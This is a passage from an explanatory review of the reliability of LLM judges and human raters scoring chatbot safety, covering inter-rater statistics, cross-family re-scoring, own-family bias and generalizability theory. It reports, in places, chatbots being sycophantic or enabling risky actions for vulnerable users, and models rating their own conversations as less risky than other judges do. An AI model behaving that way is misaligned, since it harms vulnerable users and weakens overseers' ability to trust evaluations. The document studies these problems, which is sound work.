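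The interviews are also limited evidence because people often can't report accurately how they made a decision and may rationalise it afterwards, as Oesterling and colleagues point out. With only one psychiatrist per approach, it's impossible to separate the approach from that person's habits.

A revised rubric would provide a better test by asking separately whether an answer discloses that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care. If A and C agreed on both questions, the old rubric's ambiguity would explain much of the gap in their scores. They might still disagree about how serious a missing disclaimer is, which would be a difference of principle.

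Oesterling and colleagues propose a way to study raters' standards without interviewing them. Their software marks which of 483 concepts, such as a mention of ammunition, appear in each text. For each rater, it then fits a simple rule that predicts the rater's labels from these concepts. Comparing the rules shows which content each rater treats as unsafe. The rules predicted the labels of AI raters with over 80% accuracy. The rules can show that two raters use different standards, but people still have to work out whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a vague rubric or a difference of values.

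### Many raters for each conversation

Most projects that collect safety ratings use three to five raters. With only three, it's hard to tell an unusual individual from someone whose view is common in the wider population. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings from 123 people in the United States who rated the same 350 conversations, in each of which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. It also contains another 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

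Aroyo and colleagues treat differences between raters as diversity and don't assume that researchers should remove them. They publish every rating with the rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. Suppose 40 of 104 raters consider an answer unsafe. A majority vote would label it safe, but a majority of three raters drawn at random from the same pool would consider it unsafe about a third of the time. If 20 of the 40 belong to a group of 25 raters, then 80% of that group consider the answer unsafe, compared with 25% of everyone else. The majority label doesn't show this difference, which a chatbot developer might want to know about before releasing the product to that group.

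Disagreement can also show which answers need a closer look. Jafari and colleagues suggest that where experts disagree most, a chatbot should behave more cautiously or a person should review the case.

Researchers can treat disagreement as information and still exclude some ratings. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These filters are sensible, but a rater who sincerely holds a strict standard can also give uniform labels. Psychiatrist C gave nearly uniform boundary scores and explained them clearly in the interview. It would be safer to ask such raters for their reasons, or check how they rate a few very clear cases, before excluding them.

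Demographic groups are also only a rough guide to people's views. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories. It adds that demographics can still be a useful substitute because data on values is expensive to collect.

### Whose standard a single score reflects

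A benchmark usually has to produce one score per model, and a developer has to decide whether to release a product, so reporting that experts disagree is not enough. If the same people rate every model, averaging their scores is a reasonable way to compare models, since constant differences in how severely they rate cancel out. Some disagreements also have a right answer, such as whether a crisis number works in the user's country, and there is little reason to preserve mistaken ratings in those cases.

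An average can misrepresent the judgment of every rater who contributed to it. If psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the mean is 3. In the rubric used by Jafari and colleagues, a 3 means that the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, and neither psychiatrist judged it that way. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it creates a standard that nobody explicitly chose.

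Replacing the average with a detailed rubric improves agreement, but the people who write the rubric then choose between conflicting views of what is safe. This can be legitimate, since a crisis service may want every answer to state that it comes from an AI, while the provider of a general assistant may not. Whichever method it uses, a study that gives one score should also report who rated the answers, who wrote any rubric and how it combined conflicting ratings. Jafari and colleagues go further and recommend that experts describe their clinical approach before they start rating, so that the study can publish results for each approach.

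### When a judge agrees "as well as people do"

Developers often defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether answers broke particular rules in a rubric. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The figure for agreement between annotators comes from 90 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 94%, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for the same raters appearing in multiple comparisons.

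When a language model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, the value of that result depends on how well the people agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had language models repeat the labelling from 14 published studies. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, alpha among people averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven, alpha among people averaged only 0.28, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44 with people. The models matched or exceeded the human benchmark in those seven studies mainly because it was so low.

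The model of true scores and errors shows what this means. If the judge's errors are unrelated to people's errors, then:

correlation of judge with one person = correlation of judge with true score × √(reliability of one person)

The true score here is the average rating that infinitely many similar people would give. If one person's reliability is 0.28, even a perfect judge would correlate at only √0.28, or 0.53, with that person's ratings. A judge that agrees with people only as well as they agree with each other, at 0.28, correlates at 0.53 with the true score, so the two share 28% of their variance. If reliability were 0.90, a judge that matched it would share 90%. Alpha isn't exactly a correlation, but the same logic applies. A judge that matches human agreement is about as good as one of the people rating, which may not be very good when reliability is low.

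High raw agreement can be almost meaningless when one label dominates. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three judges agreed with the human consensus on 96% to 98% of the yes-or-no labels, similar to the 97% agreement among the annotators. But one label was so common that a judge that always chose it would probably have agreed about as often.

The comparison should also use the same kind of human rating on both sides. Bentley and colleagues' main judge, GPT-4o, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among individual clinicians. But a consensus contains less error than one person's rating, so it's easier to agree with. Adding the judge to the panel as an extra rater is a fairer comparison, and it gave an alpha of 0.76, still close to the clinicians' 0.77. But the four judges they tested missed between 15% and 23% of the consensus ratings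 of "High Potential for Harm".

Average agreement can also hide the fact that a judge has adopted one person's standard. If a judge copied psychiatrist A's scores exactly, it would agree perfectly with A, and it would agree with B and C as well as A does. Its average agreement with the three psychiatrists would therefore be higher than their average agreement with each other, even though it had ignored B and C. A team can detect this by reporting the judge's agreement with each rater separately.

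In Tiwari's study, the lowest correlation between any two of the nine human raters was 0.939, so disagreement among them can't explain why the judges' correlations with the human average were only about 0.3.

When an LLM judge agrees poorly with human raters, the cause is unclear unless we know how well the humans agree with each other. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four LLM judges with three clinical experts on answers to 1,000 mental health conversations. The consistency ICC between judge and experts, calculated from average scores for each model tested, was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance but 0.26 to 0.69 for safety. Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety may require expertise that the judges lack. That may be so, but the experts' average safety scores were all between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left few differences for a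 judge to reproduce. The paper's main text doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so the low figures could also reflect disagreement among them.

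## Re-scoring with a judge from a second model family

When clinicians are scarce, a team can have a judge from a second model family (another developer's models) score the same answers. This can reveal two kinds of error that re-running the original judge can't. The original judge may favour answers written by models from its own family, and it may interpret the rubric in a way that other models don't.

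Suppose the rubric in the opening example gives a point for referring the user to human help. A Claude judge gives the point to any reply that suggests talking to someone, while a GPT judge requires a named service. If the chatbot told the user to call a friend, the Claude judge would give the point in every run, and its intra-rater reliability would look perfect. Re-scoring with the GPT judge would reveal the difference, but someone would still have to decide which reading the rubric's writers intended.

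### Errors that two judges share

The comparison is only informative if the judges' errors are not strongly correlated. Let q be the share of the variance in each judge's scores that comes from the correct scores, meaning those that a correct reading of the rubric would give. If the two judges' errors are equally large and unrelated to the correct scores, then:

correlation between judges = q + (1 − q) × r

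Here r is the correlation between the judges' errors. The correlation between the judges' scores equals q if their errors are independent, but overstates q if they share errors. The table shows this for correlations of 0.84 and 0.91, the headline figures of two studies discussed below.

| Correlation between errors (r) | q if the judges correlate at 0.84 | q if the judges correlate at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
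| 0 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

There is little direct evidence on r for judges from different families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated r for repeated runs of the same judge on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A formula that treated the runs as independent voters mispredicted the accuracy of their majority vote by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a formula that included the correlation. Panels that mixed families also did worse than independent voters would have, which shows that their errors overlapped but doesn't measure the size of the overlap.

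*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. The overlap in errors may therefore be growing, and using a judge from a different developer does not guarantee that its errors will be independent.

Judges from one family seem to agree more with each other than with judges from other families. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared three Claude judges with a trio of small judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For news summaries, average weighted kappa was 0.71 among the Claude judges and 0.58 in the mixed trio. The corresponding figures were 0.41 and 0.38 for medical conversations, and 0.70 and 0.64 for chats about a topic. The Claude trio included larger models, so the gap may be partly due to size. Kappa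 also counts agreement on correct verdicts, so these figures don't measure r.

The same study gives an example of two families making the same mistake. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and an answer meets one of these criteria only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a bad answer made up entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the answer failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also gave it a passing score, without an explanation. Similarly, Mixtral and Claude 3 Sonnet both favoured the apologetic copies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, so comparing those two judges would not have exposed the bias.

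A team with some gold labels (ratings it treats as correct) can estimate r for its own judges. Suppose each of two judges gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 10% of the labelled answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. If both are wrong on 5% instead, r, the correlation between their errors, is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90), or 0.44. The judges agree on every answer that both get wrong, so checking only the disagreements would miss half of each judge's errors.

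### SIM-VAIL: 810 conversations scored twice

One of the largest comparisons of safety ratings by judges from two model families comes from SIM-VAIL, a test of how chatbots treat users with mental health problems. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The paper was published as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the study with 39 scored dimensions mentioned earlier.

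An "auditor" model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns, which gave 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation, and GPT-5.2 then re-scored them all. The analysis focused on 13 of the 39 dimensions that three psychiatrists had chosen as relevant to mental health, including sycophancy, enabling risky actions and fostering dependence.

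The two judges' scores on the first principal component had a rank correlation of 0.91. This component is the weighted sum of the 13 dimensions that captures the most of their variance (62.4%). It mostly measures how concerning a conversation is overall, and has a correlation of 0.97 with the separate score for "concerning behavior".

A composite can have a much higher correlation than its parts because disagreements on single dimensions tend to cancel out. If all 13 dimensions were equally correlated with one another, a first component with 62.4% of the variance would imply a correlation of about 0.59 between any two. Suppose the judges agree about how bad a conversation is in general but not about which dimensions are to blame, so that a score from one judge correlates at only 0.57 with a score from the other, whether or not the dimension is the same. The correlation between their composites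 is then:

(169 × 0.57) / (13 + 156 × 0.593) = 0.91

The numerator of the overall correlation covers all 13 × 13 pairs of dimensions across the two judges. The denominator is the variance of one judge's composite, which includes 13 variances and 156 correlations between different dimensions. An overall correlation of 0.91 is therefore compatible with nearly perfect agreement on every dimension, but also with an average correlation of only 0.57 on the individual dimensions, some of which could be lower.

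Weilnhammer and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 pooled across the risk dimensions. Pooling can raise a coefficient, as it may have done in the two studies of clinicians. Researchers who draw conclusions about sycophancy need the correlation for sycophancy alone. In Han and Kim's preliminary ratings of news summaries, the same five judges had an alpha of 0.76 for factual consistency, 0.61 for coherence, 0.47 for relevance and 0.34 for fluency. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise found that agreement depended heavily on the safety criterion.

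Weilnhammer and colleagues did test their judge on each dimension in another way. They told Grok-4 to write replies that deserved the lowest or highest risk score on a given dimension, then had the judge score them. For the median dimension, a high-risk reply outscored a low-risk one 98% of the time. This shows that the judge can distinguish extreme replies, which is much easier than distinguishing a 4 from a 6.

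The intraclass correlation was 0.75 across the three regenerated conversations for each combination of user and chatbot. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.91 because regeneration adds the chatbot's own variation.

### Own-family preference or a lenient judge?

One of the study's reviewers, whose comments are in the published *Peer Review File*, noticed that Claude consistently rated Claude's responses as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. This could be own-family preference, but Claude could also be more lenient towards every chatbot. To separate the two, both judges have to score both families. In this invented example, the GPT judge is 0.8 points stricter in general, and each judge takes 0.3 points off the risk scores of its own family:

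| Chatbots | Claude judge | GPT judge | Own-family judge minus other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 2.7 | 3.8 | −1.1 |
| OpenAI's | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

The last column averages −0.3, which is the own-family preference. The difference in severity cancels out because it makes the own-family judge look lenient in one row and strict in the other. A team that tested only Anthropic's chatbots would find a gap of 1.1 points and could mistake all of it for favouritism.

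Weilnhammer and colleagues ran this comparison on 180 conversations from each developer's chatbots. They found no overall own-family effect (p = 0.39), but the gap between the judges differed strongly between the two families (p < 0.001). A general difference in severity would produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if one judge favoured its own family and the other was equally harsh on its own. Scores from two judges aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A third judge, from a developer with no chatbot in the test, could help.

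The result was different when a model judged its own conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 357 conversations in which one of the four had been the chatbot. On average, a model gave its own conversations a risk score 0.9 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, than the other three models did. Differences in how harshly the models score overall can't explain much of this gap, because every model judged both its own conversations and the others', and each appears to have been the chatbot in nearly the same number of conversations.

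The models may have favoured their own style. Or a model that misses signs of mania as a chatbot may also miss them as a judge, which would fit the finding that judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Either way, a team shouldn't use a model to judge its own answers. Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis, where neither main judge was among the nine chatbots.

Re-scoring with a second judge keeps the same rubric wording and the same auditor, the model that plays the user. Weilnhammer and colleagues varied these in separate checks. One used a paraphrased rubric, and the other used an OpenAI auditor and judge with a Claude chatbot. Changing the auditor requires new conversations, so a change in the scores could come from the new auditor, the new judge or ordinary variation between runs.

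The effect of a new wording depends on whether it changes what the judge has to decide. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite whole rubrics without adding requirements, alpha among their judges for news summaries fell from 0.577 to 0.570, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. By contrast, the strict yes-or-no rubric in Chacón Sartori's study changed which model ranked first.

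### How the judges compare with doctors

After the journal's editors asked for broader human validation, the SIM-VAIL team had 27 doctors rate how concerning the chatbot's replies were in 375 single turns, each with one user message and one reply. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. On the 104 turns that at least two doctors rated, the doctors' ratings correlated with each other at 0.41. The team presents this as evidence that the judge tracks doctors' judgments at least as well as individual doctors agree with each other.

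The formula used earlier to compare judges with people implies that the 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.49/√0.41, or about 0.77, between the judge's scores and the average rating of many such doctors. A typical doctor's ratings would have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with that average. On this measure the judge did better than one doctor, but about 40% of the variance in its scores was unrelated to the doctors' shared view.

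These correlations are higher than they would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. The team drew turns from all ten levels of the judge's scores, so the sample probably had more extreme replies than the full set. It also subtracted each doctor's average rating before calculating the correlations, which removed differences in how harshly the doctors rated. The doctors' absolute-agreement ICC was only 0.31.

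The doctors' ratings also don't directly check the 0.91, because they were compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of single turns, whereas the 0.91 came from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scoring whole conversations. To find out whether two judges share errors that doctors don't make, a team would need both judges and several doctors to score the same answers.

### EMPATH: when a ranking survives and a pass mark doesn't

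Chacón Sartori's benchmark, EMPATH, shows how a difference in severity between judges can affect a study's conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently scored the same 57 conversations, 19 from each of three models. They scored each conversation on one of 19 metrics, using a scale where 10 is best. The two judges' scores were within one point of each other for 93% of conversations, differed by 0.70 points on average and correlated at 0.84.

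The 93% is weak evidence of agreement because the Claude judge gave mostly scores from 8 to 10. Two raters who each picked 8, 9 or 10 at random would be within one point 78% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 83% to 97%, because there were only 57 conversations. The correlation is more informative, although it again pools different metrics.

| Model tested | Mean from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mean from GPT-5.4 | Difference |
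|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 8.63 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 8.00 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.05 | 7.47 | 0.58 |

GPT-5.4 gave all three models lower scores but ranked them in the same order. It took 0.47 points more off Claude Opus 4.7's score than off GPT-5.5's, nearly three times the original 0.16-point gap between them. The order stayed the same because this widened GPT-5.5's lead. A shift of the same size in the other direction would have put Claude Opus 4.7 ahead by 0.31 points.

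GPT-5.4 was thus most lenient with the model from its own family. DeepSeek's model is a useful comparison because neither judge is related to it. The judges differed by 0.58 points on that model and by only 0.16 on GPT-5.5. This would fit a lean of about 0.4 points towards OpenAI's model, but with 19 conversations per model, the difference could also be chance. Chacón Sartori points out that no result depends on a judge scoring its own family. This holds for GPT-5.5's first place, since the Claude judge also put it first, but the size of its lead does depend on the judge.

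As with Rein and colleagues' two panels, changing the judge affects who passes a fixed mark more than it affects the ranking. If a regulator required an average of 8.5, Claude Opus 4.7 would pass with the Claude judge and fail with the GPT judge. With a mark of 8.0, the same would happen to DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model's result is sure to survive a change of judge only if its score is further from the mark than the difference in severity between the judges. A regulator should therefore name the judge along with the mark and reset the mark if the judge changes. Subtracting the average difference of 0.46 from the Claude judge's scores wouldn't fully solve the problem, because GPT-5.4 was not equally strict with every model.

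The judges also agreed on where each model was weak, but some of those weaknesses disappeared when Chacón Sartori ran the scenarios five more times. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for crisis detection in the original conversation but averaged 9.4 over the five new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 6 to an average of 9.3 for professional referral. Other weaknesses persisted. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 5.2 on a metric that separates empathy from manipulation. A second judge can confirm that one conversation went badly, but finding out whether the chatbot usually does badly in that situation requires generating new conversations.

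The models also differed in how much their scores varied between runs. The median standard deviation across metrics was 0.43 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.63 for GPT-5.5 and 0.75 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On one scenario about reintroducing a user's earlier trauma, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores ranged from 3 to 9 in ten runs. The spread for GPT-5.5 was smaller (0.50) with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so estimates of a chatbot's consistency also depend somewhat on the judge.

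Chacón Sartori also made a small comparison with human raters, using different conversations and another Claude judge. Two psychologists compared pairs of conversations and said which they preferred. The judge agreed with one of them on 76% of 21 pairs and with the other on 60% of 15. The psychologists agreed with each other on only 47% of 17 pairs, with an AC1 of −0.04. The paper notes that the judge agreed with the psychologists at least as well as they agreed with each other, but their agreement with each other was no better than chance.

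### Does more agreement mean better scores?

Judges from two families can agree on a score and both be wrong. If agreement were a good guide to accuracy, making judges agree more should usually bring them closer to people's ratings. Han and Kim tested this with a panel of five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

They split each rubric into clauses and found the clauses the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses to make them clearer, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way. The judges scored news summaries, medical conversations and chats about a topic with the original and edited rubrics. The table gives the change from the original rubric to the one with clarified clauses, with 95% confidence intervals.

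| Texts | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chats about a topic | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The measure of agreement with people differs between the datasets, so only the signs and intervals are comparable across rows. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the change for news summaries met this standard. The judges agreed with each other more after the clarification than before it or with the control edits, but their agreement with experts did not detectably improve. The apparent decline for medical conversations was not significant after correcting for the study's nine comparisons.

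Han and Kim suggest that an editor who sees only the judges' disagreement can't know which reading the human raters intended. The editor's new wording may lead every judge to the same wrong reading. In the referral example, adding "any suggestion to talk to another person counts" would bring the Claude and GPT judges into complete agreement. But if clinicians wanted a named crisis service, the GPT judge's scores would be worse than before the change.

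The control edits weakly support the same conclusion. On all three datasets, the judge agreed with people slightly more when randomly chosen clauses in the rubric were rewritten than when the contested clauses were. Every interval for this difference included zero, so it may be due to chance.

This experiment shows that more agreement between judges does not always mean better scores, but its positive result comes from one set of news summaries. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, which may have made those judges especially likely to interpret the edits the same way. The interval for news summaries is also consistent with a small improvement in agreement with experts. For the medical conversations, the edits affected only 5 of 34 criteria and 15% of the cases, so this was a weak test.

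The experiment also does not show that agreement on a particular answer is worthless. If two judges score an answer differently, at least one of them must be wrong, whereas matching scores are wrong only if both judges made the same mistake. Matching scores should therefore usually be more trustworthy than conflicting ones, but how much more depends on how often the judges share mistakes.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. A team should also have clinicians rate some of the answers the judges agree on, because errors both judges make can only be found there.

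## Separating the rater's error from differences between answers

Re-running a judge measures its inconsistency, and adding a second judge also measures the differences between judges. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides a way to estimate both from one set of ratings. A team can then see which error is larger and decide whether to spend its budget on more runs or more judges.

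### Where the variation in a score comes from

The model behind the intraclass correlation splits a rater's error into severity and noise. Generalizability theory adds a term for how a particular judge reacts to a particular answer:

score = overall mean + answer + judge + answer × judge + noise

The judge part is severity, and the answer × judge part is an interaction. For example, a judge may be lenient in general but harsh on any reply that overlooks a user giving away possessions. Noise now includes only the variation in scores when the same judge scores the same answer again.

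As before, the variances add up if the parts are independent:

Var(score) = Var(answer) + Var(judge) + Var(answer × judge) + Var(noise)

These four terms are the variance components. Judges and runs are "facets", meaning conditions of rating that could have been different. The wording of the prompt and the day of the rating can be facets too.

A study can measure a facet, such as the judge or the occasion, only if its design varies that facet. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that ratings from one judge with one prompt contain no variance component for the judge. If that judge always overrates long answers, the error looks like a real difference between long and short answers. Similarly, if a clinician rates everything in one afternoon, nobody can tell whether they were unusually strict that day or are always strict. A study also needs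 repeated scores from each judge for each answer to separate the judge-answer interaction from noise, as the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains.

### A worked example

Suppose two judges each score four answers twice for harm, on a scale from 1 to 10. Answer C is the chatbot's reply to the user who is giving away possessions.

| Answer | Judge 1, two runs | Judge 2, two runs | Mean |
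|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| B | 1, 3 | 6, 6 | 4 |
| C | 4, 4 | 7, 9 | 6 |
| D | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 8 |
| Mean | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Half the squared difference between the two runs in each cell estimates the noise variance. The runs match in four cells, which gives 0, and differ by 2 points in the other four, which gives 2, so the average estimate is 1.

Judge 2 scores 2 points higher on average. If the judges differed only in severity, the gap would be 2 points on every answer. The actual gaps are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so each of the eight cell means is 1 point away from the value it would have if only severity differed. The squares of these departures add up to 8. Multiplying by the two runs and dividing by the (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) degrees of freedom gives an interaction mean square of 5.33.

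The mean square for answers or judges is the sum of the squared distances of their means from 5, multiplied by the number of scores behind each mean and divided by the number of means minus one. For answers, this is 4 × 20 / 3, or 26.67. For judges, it is 8 × 2 / 1, or 16. Each mean square also includes some variation from smaller sources, which has to be subtracted.

| Source | Mean square | What it contains on average | Variance | Share |
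|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 26.67 | noise + 2 × interaction + 4 × answers | 5.33 | 54% |
| Judges | 16.00 | noise + 2 × interaction + 8 × judges | 1.33 | 14% |
| Answer × judge | 5.33 | noise + 2 × interaction | 2.17 | 22% |
| Noise | 1.00 | noise | 1.00 | 10% |

The reliability of a single score from a randomly chosen judge is therefore 0.54. With the same components, a team that only re-ran one judge would expect a reliability of (5.33 + 2.17) / (5.33 + 2.17 + 1), or 0.88, because it would be counting the interaction as part of the real differences between answers.

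A real study needs far more data than this. The judge component here is estimated from a single difference between two judges, so another pair could easily give a very different value.

### More repeats or more judges

Once a team has the variance components, it can predict the reliability of designs it hasn't tried. For the mean of k judges with r runs each:

reliability = Var(answer) / [Var(answer) + Var(judge)/k + Var(answer × judge)/k + Var(noise)/(k × r)]

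This version measures absolute agreement, so it suits uses where the level of the scores matters. When the scores are used only to compare answers, the judge term is left out, as in the consistency ICC. The table shows both versions for the worked example, with four judge calls per answer.

| Design | Reliability when the level matters | Reliability for comparisons only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 4 runs | 0.59 | 0.69 |
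| 2 judges, 2 runs each | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 4 judges, 1 run each | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Even with unlimited runs, one judge's reliability would reach only 0.60 when the level of the scores matters, because extra runs reduce only the noise. Extra judges reduce all three kinds of error, so adding judges is better than adding runs if every call costs the same.

This conclusion assumes that the new judges are acceptable substitutes for the first ones, and the choice of substitutes can change the result considerably. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed about 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to chatbots' answers to general requests. Anand estimated the reliability of each chatbot's average score, not of scores for single answers. Adding prompts makes this average more reliable, but a judge that favours certain chatbots will favour them on the new prompts too. With one judge, reliability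 therefore can't exceed Var(chatbot) / [Var(chatbot) + Var(chatbot × judge)], however many prompts there are. For MT-Bench prompts, this ceiling was 0.60 when estimated from all nine judges, which included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 when estimated from the six current judges.

A single run per judge was best at every call budget that Anand examined. With 120 calls per chatbot on MT-Bench, the best design was 30 prompts, four judges and one run. When judges compared each answer with a baseline answer instead of scoring it, the ceiling rose to 0.99, but chatbots won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

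*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to safety ratings. Three judges rated 141 answers to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and about 94% of the ratings were "safe". Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the overall average, the answer × judge interaction for 16.7%, and noise for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

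The share for noise is tiny only in the overall average, where noise largely cancels out over thousands of calls. Messing notes that noise is a large component for individual answers, so a team that wants to flag single dangerous answers may still benefit from repeated ratings. If a regulator has named one judge, that judge's severity is part of the standard, so repeated ratings are the only way to reduce random error.

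Even a study that plans single runs should repeat some of them in a pilot to estimate the noise, and check that each repeat is newly generated. In Anand's first attempt, the service that relayed the calls returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the repeats had the same response identifiers as the earlier runs.

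### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited language models as essay markers, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The audit covered 2,377 student essays and twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, with three runs per essay. The main results come from 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000.

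The judges differed widely in severity, with average scores ranging from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6). A team that chose its judge by correlation with the human marks would not see these differences, because the correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, although their average scores were 149 points apart.

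The human marks came from essay-correction websites, with one set of marks per essay and no information about who gave them. Errors in these marks may partly explain the modest correlations, but they don't affect the 219-point range, which is a difference between judges. Two trained people marked each of the 1,400 English essays in the audit, and their average severity differed by about 1% of the scale or less. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven judges will span a wider range than two people, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

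For the Brazilian essays, differences between essays made up about 60% of the variance, judge severity 16.7%, the judge × essay interaction 14.3% and noise 7.8%. With these components, the formula above gives a reliability of about 0.63 for the mean of three runs of one judge, and about 0.82 for the mean of one run from each of three judges.

Repetition made the scores stable without making them accurate. When only noise counts as error, nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run and the other three with two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's typical error was at least as large as the typical difference between the two trained markers.

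Correcting for a judge's severity reduced errors but still left many essays wrongly passed or failed. Sunkavalli estimated the average difference between each judge's scores and the human marks on 100 essays, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. This lowered the typical error from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a severe judge, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. After it, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

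These numbers come from essay ratings, so they shouldn't be used to predict how a judge will rate the safety of chatbot answers. Severity didn't carry over reliably even from one essay task to another, and rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably. The method still applies to safety ratings, as does the warning about correlations, which follows from how correlations are calculated. A safety study with a pass mark has to measure its judge's severity with its own rubric and answers.

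A reliability study should also separate the rater's error from differences between answers for each rubric dimension. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several qualities. Differences between texts made up 34.4% of the variance on average, but 74% for sentiment. A judge can also be strict on one item and lenient on another. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a paper on hate speech, suggests that language models interpret the most severe rubric items more literally than people do, but apply the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

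### Version changes and anchor answers

Commercial judges can also change during a study. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays, and in every pair the average score differed by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
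| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so the second shift could not have been predicted from the first. If a team scored last year's chatbot with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, a shift caused by the change of rater could look like a change in the chatbot.

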